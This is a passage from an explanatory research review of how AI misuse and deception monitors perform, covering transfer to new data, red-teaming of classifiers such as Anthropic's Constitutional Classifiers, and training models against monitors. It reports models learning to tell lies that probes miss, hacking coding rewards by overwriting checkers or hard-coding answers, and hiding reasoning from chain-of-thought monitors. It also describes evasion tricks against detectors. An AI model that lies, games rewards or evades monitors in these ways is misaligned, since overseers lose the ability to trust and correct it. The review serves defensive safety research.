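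Long-context and multi-turn scores were also only weakly correlated across the ten monitors (+0.23). A monitor's success on one shift was therefore weak evidence even about its success on the other, unlike for the image classifiers, whose results fell along a line.

There is also a statistical reason to distrust the low correlations. These ten classifiers were selected by their overall error, which includes every column in the table. A classifier with many misses in one column could therefore qualify only by doing well in others, which pushes the correlations down. Including all 16 classifiers removes this problem but creates a worse one.

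### Classifiers that flag nearly everything

Some of the remaining six classifiers catch attacks mainly because they flag so many prompts. One probe, which scores a prompt by its highest-scoring tokens, missed 3.94 percent of the red-teaming set and 2.70 percent of multi-turn attacks, but it also flagged 70.49 percent of the harmless multi-turn conversations and 43.97 percent of harmless long prompts. Another missed 14.15 percent of the red-teaming set and flagged 75.41 percent of the harmless conversations.

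A classifier with too low a threshold misses less in every column, so it looks good on both transfer and attacks. This produces a correlation even if the two abilities are unrelated. Across all 16 classifiers, false alarms on harmless multi-turn conversations correlate at −0.64 with red-teaming misses and −0.86 with multi-turn misses. Adjusting for those false alarms lowers the +0.75 correlation for multi-turn attacks to about +0.52, close to the figure for the ten best classifiers. The adjustment is rough because, judging by the percentages, the test had only 61 harmless conversations, so one extra false alarm moves the rate by 1.6 points.

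Kramár and colleagues also ran the comparison with missed attacks counting a fifth as much, which led to stricter thresholds for flagging. The selected design's false alarm rate on harmless multi-turn conversations fell from 11.48 to 1.64 percent, but its miss rate on the red-teaming set rose from 42.46 to 69.61 percent. The probe that had missed 3.94 percent of the red-teaming set now missed 41.53 percent.

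Even the ranking of the monitors changed with the thresholds. On the red-teaming set, the AlphaEvolve probe missed 27.61 percent with the original thresholds, compared with 43.39 percent for the attention probe. With the stricter thresholds, it missed 60.09 percent, compared with 47.56 percent. Which probe is more robust therefore depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept.

The overall pattern of correlations was roughly the same after the change. For nine of the ten best classifiers, the correlation with red-teaming misses went from +0.54 to +0.68 for multi-turn attacks and from −0.40 to −0.19 for published jailbreaks. With nine classifiers, neither set of figures is significant.

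The text monitors have the same trade-off, even though they have no explicit threshold. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the fewest red-teaming misses of the ten but the most false alarms on harmless multi-turn conversations. The researchers tried eight other sets of instructions for the text monitors, and none gave both fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the original.

The 16 classifiers also have much in common. All 13 probes read the same layer of the same model, and most are variations on a few designs, so 16 unrelated monitors could produce quite different results. AlphaEvolve also received scores on some long prompts while designing its probes, so those prompts were not entirely new to its designs.

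### How adaptive the red-teaming was

Kramár and colleagues' red-teaming set, which they call "adaptive", is closer to a fixed attack set for most of these monitors. All 16 classifiers were tested on the same prompts, and the model that wrote the prompts got no feedback from the classifier being tested. The prompts were still real attacks, because an automated rater checked that Gemini's answers to them were harmful.

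The team first tried a more persistent attacker, which made up to ten attempts at each request. After each attempt, it received feedback on whether it had got past the monitor and whether Gemini had given a harmful answer. The researchers ran it 20 times on each of 100 requests and compared it with an attacker that made a fresh first attempt each time. Using the feedback worked no better than starting afresh, so they switched to a single rewrite.

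This is some evidence that, at least for that attacker, a single rewrite was not much weaker than an attack with feedback. A better attacker might learn more from the same information. Each prompt also gets only one attempt, so the miss rates in the table don't include what a persistent user gains from repeated tries.

Some optimization did enter the red-teaming set through AlphaEvolve, which tuned the instructions for the rewriting model and raised the success rate of single attempts from 20 to 26 percent. If the monitor in that search resembled the selected probe, this could explain part of the probe's high miss rate. In early runs, some of the search's prompts were so long that they crashed the server, and the scoring counted a missing answer as a successful attack. This error inflated the success rate even though those prompts had not evaded the monitor.

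Kramár and colleagues improved transfer, especially to long prompts, but conclude that their methods "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". They add that, according to recent work, such a reduction is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. Their conclusion fits the comparison between the averaging probe and the selected one. However, the 16-classifier table doesn't measure how much worse a monitor would do against someone who kept trying to evade it.

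### Detectors of machine-written text

A larger body of work tests software that judges whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Machine-written text isn't misbehavior, so these results are evidence about how performance on natural shifts relates to performance under attack, not about any particular safety monitor.

In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested 12 existing detectors on more than six million texts from 11 language models, covering eight kinds of writing, including news, recipes and poetry. The researchers didn't train any detectors themselves because they wanted to see how well existing ones generalized. Accuracy on the unaltered texts therefore mostly measures transfer to new data, though the commercial detectors' training data isn't public.

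They also altered the machine-written texts in 11 ways to make them harder to detect. They assumed an adversary who knows nothing about the detector and gets one attempt, so the attacks were a fixed set. For each kind of writing, they set each detector's threshold to flag 5 percent of the human-written texts. This largely removes differences in false alarm rates, although one detector, ZeroGPT, couldn't be set to a rate that low on several kinds of writing.

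The detectors often failed even without an attack. On news articles, Binoculars caught every text that GPT-4 wrote with one setting but only 0.1 percent of those that Mistral wrote with another, and nobody had chosen either setting to fool the detector.

The correlations between accuracy on unaltered and altered text were again calculated from the published results, because the researchers didn't report them. With 12 detectors, a correlation must be above about 0.59 to be statistically significant.

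| Altered texts | Correlation with accuracy on unaltered text |
|---|---|
| Misspellings | +0.99 |
| Missing articles ("the", "a") | +0.94 |
| Paraphrases | +0.62 |
| Synonyms | +0.29 |
| Look-alike characters | +0.24 |
| Invisible characters | −0.01 |
| Average of all 11 alterations | +0.92 |
| Each detector's worst alteration | +0.54 |

Small changes such as misspellings left the detectors' ranking almost the same. Other changes altered the ranking a lot, apparently because they affected something that only some detectors relied on. Replacing words with synonyms lowered Binoculars from 79.6 to 43.5 percent but raised one older detector from 56.7 to 79.4 percent. Dugan and colleagues suspect that the synonyms, which came from a language model of the same era as the older detector, made the text more like that detector's training data.

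Some detectors flagged nearly every text altered with invisible characters, and others flagged almost none. The high scores probably don't reflect good detection, since those detectors might well have flagged human writing that contained the same characters.

The last two rows of the table matter most for comparing transfer with attack. Averaged over all 11 alterations, accuracy under attack closely follows accuracy on unaltered text, so a buyer could reasonably predict one from the other. But when an adversary can try several alterations, only the worst result matters, and the correlation drops to +0.54. The correlation between accuracy on each detector's worst kind of writing and accuracy under its worst alteration is +0.37. The attacks and detectors are the same in both rows, so how well transfer appears to predict robustness depends heavily on whether the adversary can choose the alteration.

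Good results on unaltered text can hide a detector's weakness to particular attacks. Originality, a commercial product, had the best accuracy on unaltered text, at 85.0 percent. It did even better on paraphrases, at 96.7 percent, but caught only 9.3 percent of texts with look-alike characters and 4.9 percent of those with invisible ones.

RADAR had the opposite profile. Its developers trained it alongside a paraphrasing model that was being trained to evade it. It ranked fifth on unaltered text, at 70.9 percent, but its lowest score under attack was 59.3 percent, higher than the lowest score of any of the other 11 detectors. It caught only 14.1 percent of unaltered film reviews, however. RADAR is some evidence that a detector can resist these attacks without transferring well, though anyone free to choose the topic could evade it with an unaltered film review.

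### When the attacks are known in advance

A later competition used the same data and found much closer agreement between scores with and without attacks. In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, Dugan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report both totals for 26 detectors, and the correlation between them is +0.99. The best detectors caught 99.4 percent of unattacked texts and 97.7 percent in the test with attacks, each at a 5 percent false alarm rate.

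But most of these detectors had trained on the same language models, kinds of writing and attacks that appeared in the test. Contestants also had the program that produced the altered texts. The near-perfect correlation was therefore measured on familiar text and attacks, without a natural shift or an adversary who responds to the detector. Dugan and colleagues warn that success under these conditions doesn't imply that a detector will generalize to unseen models.

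The competition does show that a known attack can quickly become much less effective. Look-alike characters had reduced Originality's detection rate to 9.3 percent, but one of the leading entries caught 97.3 percent of those texts.

In a smaller study, *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) tested detectors separately on unfamiliar data and on attacks. They trained five detectors on one collection of human and ChatGPT answers, then tested them on a second collection and on answers from the first that another model had rewritten to sound more human. All scores are AUROC.

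| Detector | Original collection | Second collection | Original collection, heavily rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.964 | 0.953 | 0.879 |
| RoBERTa | 0.990 | 0.944 | 0.962 |
| ELECTRA | 0.942 | 0.954 | 0.857 |
| DistilBERT | 0.990 | 0.946 | 0.857 |
| DeBERTa | 0.885 | 0.525 | 0.900 |

DeBERTa scored close to chance on the second collection, but its score did not drop when the rewriting model reworked familiar answers. DistilBERT transferred well but had the largest drop under rewriting. At its fixed threshold, the share of machine-written answers it caught fell from 99.5 to 67.5 percent.

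The rank correlation between the last two columns is −0.60, but it deserves little weight because there are only five detectors, and four of them scored within 0.01 of each other on the second collection. DeBERTa's result alone is more informative, because it is another case of a detector that withstood an attack on familiar material but failed on new material.

Milder rewriting made the answers from the original collection easier to detect for four of the five detectors. Baidya and colleagues think the rewriting model added recognizable patterns of its own. An attack that nobody has tested against the detector can make answers easier to catch, which is another reason a monitor's score on fixed attacks may overstate how well it resists evasion.

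Training on more varied data may help monitors both generalize and resist attacks. *WaveDetect* (2026) tests text detectors on 11 attacks and on medical and legal writing absent from their training. It reports that adding data from specific subject areas made its own detector significantly more robust to attacks. Similarly, the attention probe improved on the red-teaming set after training on long prompts. The extra data could explain both improvements, even if generalizing to new data does not itself protect a monitor from attacks.

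Baidya and colleagues didn't test rewriting aimed at a particular detector, which they leave to future work. *RAID* and the later competition didn't test it either.

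## Experiments that train a model against a monitor

Those comparisons mostly used attacks not designed for a particular monitor. When a model is trained against a monitor, every training step adjusts the model in response to that specific monitor.

A user who gets a request past a monitor has found one wording that works but hasn't changed the model. When a model is trained against a monitor, what it learns from one prompt can affect its behavior on all the others. In the first experiment below, the model wrote 150,000 answers during training and received a score for each.

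Training can change both a model's text and its activations, but the two main sets of experiments below mostly test changes in the text. The researchers ran the trained model's text through a copy of the original model and applied the probe to that copy's activations, so only changes in the text could make the probe fail.

Developers have good reason to use monitors in training, because models can learn to cheat and a penalty from a monitor is an obvious remedy. In *Steering RL Training*, a small model, Qwen3-4B, earned a reward for solving programming problems, but it could also earn the reward by overwriting the function that checked its code. It learned to cheat within about 100 training steps in every run the researchers observed, and then cheated 79 percent of the time.

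Training pressure can also arise by accident. Anthropic unintentionally trained against the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. This was at least the company's second such incident.

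### A lie detector that influences training

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether training with a lie detector makes a model honest or teaches it to tell lies the detector misses. They built a dataset of 65,000 conversations called DolusChat. In each one, the model has some background information and receives a question about it. The dataset supplies one truthful answer and one deceptive answer. The experiment had four steps:

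1. They trained a linear probe on 5 percent of the conversations to tell deceptive answers from truthful ones.
2. They ran the probe on most of the rest. Deceptive answers that it flagged went to a careful reviewer, who usually chose the truthful answer instead. Deceptive answers that it missed went to a hurried reviewer, who usually chose the lie. A formula stood in for both reviewers.
3. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the reviewers' choices.
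4. They asked the trained model new questions, and GPT-4o judged whether its answers were deceptive.

The formula gave an undetected lie 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1. With these values, the reviewers chose the lie 73 percent of the time when the probe had missed it and 12 percent of the time when the probe had flagged it.

Suppose the probe catches a share t of lies. A model that lies without regard to the probe then earns, on average,

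reward for lying = −1 · t + 2 · (1 − t) = 2 − 3t

At t = 0.7 this is −0.1, below the 1 point for telling the truth. Indiscriminate lying scores higher than telling the truth only if the probe catches less than a third of lies. But a model that tells only the lies the probe misses earns 2 points whatever t is. If a model lies most of the time even though the probe catches more than a third of ordinary lies, it has probably learned which lies the probe misses.

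Cundy and Gleave varied the share of lies the probe caught by moving its threshold. They also compared two training algorithms. With GRPO (group relative preference optimization), the model writes eight answers to each question, a reward model scores them, and training reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. The reward model is a second network trained to predict the reviewers' choices. With DPO (direct preference optimization), the model learns only from answers already in the dataset, so it can't try out new lies and learn which ones work.

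The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B gave deceptive answers to about 22 percent of questions.

| Algorithm | Lies the probe caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly once the probe caught less than about 70 percent of lies. The trained models then answered most questions deceptively, and the probe missed nearly all of those answers. With DPO, the share of deceptive answers rose gradually and stayed below 25 percent at realistic detection rates.

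A third factor was how far training could move the model. GRPO includes a penalty, called KL regularization, for drifting from a reference model, which in this case was mostly honest. When the probe caught about 70 percent of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90 percent of answers, while a strong one brought deception close to zero. When the probe caught about 90 percent, the penalty's strength mattered much less.

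A higher detection rate probably helped partly because it left the reward model fewer undetected lies to learn from. Out of 58,500 deceptive answers, a probe that catches 57 percent misses about 25,000, while one that catches 95 percent misses about 2,900. When Cundy and Gleave used a reward model that learned more efficiently, the probe's detection rate had to be roughly 15 percentage points higher before training produced an honest model. A detection rate that is safe with one training process may therefore be too low for a more capable one.

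### What detector accuracy predicted

The probe's detection rate on familiar data predicted the outcome of GRPO training well. Its AUROC could not predict it, because Cundy and Gleave changed only the threshold, which doesn't affect AUROC. The AUROC was about 0.99 whether the trained model lied 8 percent of the time or 93 percent.

Their main result provides little evidence about out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy because every run used the same kind of probe, trained on the same kind of data. The experiment therefore couldn't compare probes that generalize well with probes that generalize poorly. The training and test conversations also came from the same dataset.

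The researchers did test one deceptive answer in several unfamiliar forms. On a scale where 1 means certainly a lie, the probe scored the answer above 0.999 in casual English, Russian and verse, but only 0.07 when they had worded it to evade the probe. On this one example, the probe generalized very well but failed against deliberate evasion.

High accuracy on familiar data isn't always enough either. In a student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found that a simple probe could identify a small model's correct solutions to arithmetic puzzles almost perfectly. When they added the probe's score to the training reward, the model's performance collapsed. One difference is that Cundy and Gleave's probe only helped label the data and never scored the model's answers directly.

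### Detectors trained on other data

A follow-up study, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), compared detectors trained on different data. It repeated the procedure with a variant of GRPO on Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of up to 32 billion. With a probe that caught 99 percent of lies, the share of undetected deceptive answers fell from 34 percent for the smallest Llama model to 14 percent for the largest.

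They then replaced the DolusChat probe with probes trained on other data. They trained one set on MASK, a collection of about 1,000 examples in which the instructions pressure the model to lie, and another on 612 simple factual claims, half of them false.

For a given share of lies caught, the MASK probes led to about as much undetected deception as the DolusChat probe did, especially when they caught at least 90 percent of lies. But they raised many more false alarms. At a 90 percent detection rate, the DolusChat probe flagged less than 3 percent of truthful answers on every model with more than a billion parameters, while the MASK probes flagged more than 30 percent of them on Qwen models. At a 99 percent detection rate, a MASK probe on Llama-3.1-8B flagged about half of all truthful answers.

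They also trained two probes on different parts of MASK. One had a consistently lower AUROC on DolusChat and many more false alarms, yet the models trained with the two probes had very similar rates of undetected deception. In this experiment, the probe that transferred worse was not easier to evade.

That result depends on holding the detection rate fixed, so that poor transfer shows up as false alarms. A careful reviewer corrected those false alarms, so they added review work but did no harm. A developer who can review only 3 percent of truthful answers would have to raise the threshold of a poorly transferring probe until it caught far fewer lies. Training could then teach the model to lie, as it did in Cundy and Gleave's runs with low detection rates. Poor transfer can therefore weaken a monitor under training pressure by lowering its detection rate.

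A cheaper version of the procedure removed the careful reviewer and penalized every flagged answer, whether or not it was deceptive. Undetected deception stayed surprisingly close to its level with the reviewer, even when about half of truthful answers were flagged. Cundy and Gleave had seen some increase in deception when they tried this version with a detection rate of about 95 percent.

A detector with a high overall AUROC can also rarely catch one kind of lie. In a separate check, Hollinsworth and colleagues divided Llama models' lies into those that followed an instruction to deceive and those told without one. They compared each lie's score with that of a truthful answer to the same question. The probes ranked the lie higher 90 to 100 percent of the time if the model had been told to deceive, but only 53 to 72 percent of the time if it hadn't. At the threshold in use, the probe flagged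 9 percent of the 8-billion-parameter model's uninstructed lies and 2 percent of the 70-billion-parameter model's.

The researchers don't take this as strong evidence that the probe is broken, because many of the spontaneous lies are subtle and several reveal the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer does. But training that rewards undetected lies would probably favor the kinds the probe misses, even if they are rare in the test data.

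### Evaded and degraded monitors

A monitor can stop working after training in two ways. It is evaded if misbehavior scores lower than before, so more of it falls below the threshold set before training. It is degraded if it gets worse at telling misbehavior from good behavior. In the earlier example, every transcript scored 0.30 lower, so the monitor was evaded but not degraded, and a new threshold would have restored its performance.

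Similarly, in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, nearly all answers from the model that lied 93 percent of the time scored below the probe's threshold, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of the lies but also caused more false alarms.

In July 2026, researchers measured evasion and degradation separately in a coding experiment. They gave Qwen3-8B programming problems and rewarded any code that passed a visible test. The model could pass by writing the expected answer into its code without solving the problem, which the researchers counted as a hack. Models that stayed honest solved at most about 60 percent of the problems, so hacking paid unless a monitor penalized it. Apart from a small penalty for length, the reward was

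reward = task score − λ × suspicion

where the task score is 1 for passing the test and 0 for failing, suspicion is the monitor's score from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, a successful hack that looks 95 percent suspicious earns 0.05, and one that looks 45 percent suspicious earns 0.55.

The researchers used two text monitors and two probes:

- The weak text monitor was Haiku 3, an older Anthropic model. Its AUROC on example hacks was 0.90.
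- The strong text monitor was a DeepSeek chat model with an AUROC of 0.99.
- One probe had trained on honest and hacked solutions to these same problems, all written by people.
- The other was a deception probe trained on other data.

Each text monitor came in two versions, one that read only the model's final output and one that also read its reasoning, for six monitors in all. Each run penalized one monitor's score and held out the others. Control runs had no penalty.

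To measure degradation, they used

d′ = (average suspicion of hacks − average suspicion of honest solutions) / standard deviation

If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. A d′ of 3.75 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.996, and a d′ of 0 corresponds to guessing.

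The strong text monitor resisted evasion best. When trained against it, the model started hacking only if the penalty was very low, and the few hacks that lowered the monitor's suspicion score often lowered it only from 1.0 to 0.9. The weak text monitor was much easier to evade. A model that had learned to evade one version of it could usually evade the other.

Again, the monitor that was more accurate before training resisted evasion better. Neither text monitor had been trained for this task, so the figures of 0.90 and 0.99 partly measure transfer. But the DeepSeek model is also more capable in general, and comparing two text monitors can't show whether accuracy or capability made the difference.

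The two probes give more direct evidence on whether OOD accuracy predicts resistance, because one was trained on the task and the other had to transfer to it. In the one run the researchers describe in detail, both lost all ability to tell hacks from honest solutions. The researchers warn against concluding from their results that one kind of probe generally degrades more than the other. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, since one probe is meant to detect hacks and the other deception.

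### Spillover to held-out monitors

In that run, the reward depended only on the version of the weak text monitor that read both reasoning and output. All the other monitors were held out, but training degraded them too. For the strong text monitor that also read the reasoning, d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25 and AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810. For the weak monitors and the probes, d′ fell to about zero.

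These monitors failed in different ways. The weak ones stopped giving hacks high scores, so they were both evaded and degraded. The strong ones still gave hacks high scores but had begun to give them to honest solutions too. The probes came to score everything as suspicious. An operator who watched only the scores of known hacks would have noticed nothing wrong with the strong monitors or the probes.

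On average, the spillover was smaller and harder to predict. Training against text monitors led to mild evasion of the probes. Training against probes seemed to lead to evasion of the text monitors less often, though the estimates are very uncertain. Most monitors degraded slightly even in control runs, probably because the model's behavior changed as it learned to hack. Beyond that effect, training against a probe degraded all the text monitors quite strongly, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe. Training against a strong text monitor seemed to make most of the other monitors better at recognizing hacks.

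The researchers trained one starting model only a few dozen times, on one kind of task, and their averages for evasion and degradation include only runs in which the hacking rate passed 10 percent at some point. The experiment is good evidence that a held-out monitor can fail even when it doesn't influence the reward, but weak evidence about how often that happens or which pairs of monitors are safest.

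Spillover can also occur between a model's output and its reasoning. *CoT Monitoring* (Baker et al., 2025) found that a modest amount of training against a chain-of-thought monitor can improve a model's behavior, but can also produce reasoning in which the monitor no longer detects the misbehavior. One proposed solution is to penalize only the output.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* tested that solution. In one task, Qwen3-4B answered questions whose correct answers the researchers had chosen at random, so it could do well only by using a hint. Training penalized outputs that mentioned the hint. Afterwards the model still relied on the hint but mentioned it much less often in its reasoning too. In a second task, Qwen3-8B could reliably find the right answer only by reading the program that checked it. The model kept reading the program, but a monitor found fewer mentions of this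 in its reasoning. Both results are averages over ten runs.

A third task provides less convincing evidence. Penalizing a certain algebraic expression in the output also removed it from the reasoning. The researchers accept that this wasn't concealment, because writing the expression was itself the behavior the monitor was meant to detect.

They identify two causes of this spillover. The same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so training that changes one can also change the other. Reasoning that looks safe also tends to lead to output that looks safe, so training reinforces both. Two countermeasures, used together, removed the spillover in the second task without much loss of reward, but in the hint task they reduced the reward almost to zero.

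### Whether probes resist training better than text monitors

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, by FAR.AI's deception team, argues that probes are harder to evade than text monitors in typical reinforcement learning, even though activations can change easily when training targets them directly. The team's reasons are that models need the representations a probe reads and that ordinary training puts less pressure on activations than on outputs. The team also reports surprisingly little optimization against probes in its own experiments.

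The team is less confident about transfer, but says that probes may generalize less well than text monitors. If it is right on both points, text monitors would transfer better but be easier to evade through training. Transfer would then be a misleading guide for choosing between a probe and a text monitor, even if it were useful for choosing between two probes.

The coding experiment is a poor test of this view. Its probes did worse than the strong text monitor, but they read the original model's activations, so the results don't show whether the trained model still represented its deception in a form a probe could read.

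Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted new probes to the activations of their trained Llama models and found about the same rates of undetected deception as with the original probes. Training had apparently changed what the models wrote without making their activations harder to read. This fits FAR.AI's view, but the experiment did not reward models for changing their activations.

When training rewards a model for lowering the scores of a probe on its own activations, the probe's design seems to matter. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) summarizes an experiment of this kind by Gupta and Jenner (2025). In that experiment, probes that score individual tokens became highly vulnerable, while probes that use the highest token score or learn which tokens to weight most heavily remained robust.

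A probe that fails after training may also never have measured what its developers thought it did. *The Truth Was Never Gone* discusses yes-or-no tasks in which instructions prescribe the model's answer. As long as the prescribed answer is true, a probe that tracks only that answer can look like a truth detector. When the instructions call for a lie, the probe's AUROC falls below 0.5 because the prescribed answer is now the opposite of the true one, even if the activations still contain the truth. Researchers who saw such a score after training might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth, when the probe had failed to generalize.

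## Red-teaming of deployed misuse monitors

Users of a deployed model get far less feedback than a training process does, but they can keep trying for weeks. Developers use red-teaming to estimate how well a monitor will resist these users. People or programs search for requests that evade the monitor, with limited time or attempts and some feedback on each attempt.

A test set measures how often a monitor misses cases chosen beforehand, while red-teaming records who searched for ways to evade the monitor, for how long, and what they found. If the red-teamers succeed, the monitor has a weakness, but if they fail, a better attacker or one with more resources might still find one.

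Red-teaming results can depend heavily on the attacker. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) ran two automated attackers against Beam, a large language model from their company, Reflection AI, with the same 100 harmful objectives and the same defenses. With up to 256 queries per objective, an established attacker succeeded on 54 percent of the objectives and the team's own attacker succeeded on 84 percent. The team's attacker needed 30 queries per objective to reach a 50 percent success rate, while the established one needed 131.

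### Anthropic's two-stage monitor

Anthropic has published a detailed record of red-teaming its Constitutional Classifiers, which block jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are trained on synthetic data generated using a written "constitution" on this subject. The 2025 version used one classifier for prompts and another for responses. It required 23 percent more computation and refused 0.38 percent of real traffic.

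Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a successor that works in two stages while the model is writing:

1. A linear probe reads the model's activations and scores every exchange, meaning the prompt together with the response so far.
2. If that score passes a threshold, a stronger classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange too. The system then combines the two scores:

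final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

An alarm from the probe only triggers a second check, so the system can tolerate many false alarms from it. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system marked 0.05 percent of queries for refusal. The system needed 3.5 percent of the extra computation that the older design required. However, exchanges that the probe scores below the threshold never reach the stronger classifier, so the system cannot catch misuse that the probe misses.

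The 0.05 percent is the share of all traffic refused, which isn't quite a false positive rate because some of the refused queries may have been harmful. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate is at most about 0.05 percent. The drop from 0.38 percent overstates the new design's improvement, since the team's rebuilt version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073 percent.

According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of research papers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now deploy systems whose first stage is a probe.

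### What the red-teamers found

Anthropic gave red-teamers eight questions about these weapons and offered up to $35,000 for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of an unguarded model's answer. A "high-risk vulnerability" was a strategy that worked on more than five questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts |
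|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers (2025 design, rebuilt) | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Probe, then a classifier (final system) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a strategy that worked on all eight questions, whereas four of the 13 vulnerabilities found in the rebuilt 2025 design worked on all eight.

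The rate of one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts measures how much searching it took to find a weakness, not how often misuse would succeed afterwards. Whoever found the vulnerability could keep using it on at least six of the eight questions until Anthropic fixed it.

The counts are also small enough for chance to matter. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12 percent of the time. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the 2025 design's rate. That is better evidence of improvement, though still statistically borderline.

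The test conditions also changed between systems. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, shifted the rewards towards strategies that work on every question, and gave participants sample questions with scoring guides. The guides probably helped the attackers, which would make the final system's low rate more impressive. But the new questions may have been harder, which would make it less impressive.

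### Broader data, better design or patching

The results are better evidence for improving a monitor's design than for broadening its training data. The first two systems in the table both used classifiers fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5 on synthetic data from the same process. The second system had the existing prompt classifier read the response as well, without special training. The discovery rate fell by half, although the second system's rate is based on only two finds.

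Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on about a quarter of the available examples and found that adding more did not improve it, but changing its design did. In tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers, the probe did better when it read every layer of the model rather than a few, and when its training method emphasized the most suspicious stretches of text. The best probe missed about 1.4 percent of these attacks.

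Combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. All of them were trained on the same kind of data, but the probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The overlap in the monitors' blind spots therefore seems to have depended on each one's input as well as its training data.

Patching also contributed. The team replaced the 2025 design after further red-teaming exposed two classes of attack that got past it, so the new design was a response to known attacks. The test on recorded exchanges used only red-teamers whose work had never gone into classifier training, which suggests that other red-teamers' work had. No experiment separates the three explanations for the final system, because Anthropic changed the first stage and the guarded model at the same time.

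During development, bugs in the software surrounding the classifiers also created effective jailbreaks. Attacking the whole service can reveal such bugs, which a test set run on the classifier alone would miss. The team also warns that relying only on synthetic tests can lead developers to overfit to a limited set of cases.

### Stronger attackers

No participant in the bounty program found a strategy that worked on all eight questions against the third system in the table. Expert red-teamers outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the bounty result reflected the participants' limits as well as the monitor's strength.

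*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how Anthropic also gave two government institutes access to test its systems at several stages of development. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic writes that it may in future face attackers more sophisticated than it can simulate with methods such as the bounty program. It aims to develop red-teaming that outperforms the program's hundreds of participants combined.

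In November 2026 Anthropic announced Anvil, an automated red-teamer built on Claude. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported the results in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). In one bounty program against a biosecurity classifier, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than human testers did in 23 of 24 biosecurity comparisons and tied in the other. It also got past the cybersecurity safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours each time.

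A few hundred hours of human red-teaming that finds nothing serious is therefore weaker evidence of a monitor's robustness than it seemed at the start of 2026. It may still indicate how well the monitor resists ordinary users, but not how well it resists someone with a capable automated attacker.

### A probe that transfers well

The Reflection AI study reports both transfer and attack results for one probe, the Iris Cyber Probe, which detects cyber misuse. The probe reads one layer of Beam's activations at every token and keeps a running memory of the conversation. Alfano and colleagues trained it on more than a million labelled passages from conversations with AI agents. These conversations came from real deployments, outside vendors, and a synthetic campaign in which an automated red-teamer talked to a model.

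The threshold was set to flag at most 5 percent of harmless conversations in a validation set. On new conversations from the same sources, the probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages, compared with 72.7 percent for a text monitor built on Kimi K3. A probe with an attention design like those Google and OpenAI have described for their own probes caught 88.4 percent. The monitors performed almost equally well on whole conversations, where one flag anywhere is enough. The first probe caught 94.1 percent of harmful conversations, the text monitor 92.6 percent and the attention probe 93.0 percent.

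To measure transfer within the synthetic campaign, Alfano and colleagues trained probes under one condition, tested them under another, and compared each with a probe trained under the test condition. The scores are AUROC restricted to false positive rates below 10 percent, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Training condition → test condition | Trained under the test condition | Trained under the other condition |
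|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools → working tools | 0.903 | 0.892 |
| Working tools → simulated tools | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 conversations → Beam conversations | 0.926 | 0.897 |
| Beam conversations → DeepSeek V4.1 conversations | 0.919 | 0.926 |
| Direct requests → adversarial requests | 0.917 | 0.910 |
| Adversarial requests → direct requests | 0.935 | 0.934 |

Most of these shifts barely reduced the probes' performance. In the DeepSeek rows, only the source of the text changed, since every probe read Beam's activations. A probe trained only on direct requests did well on adversarial ones, but nobody had written the adversarial requests to evade a probe.

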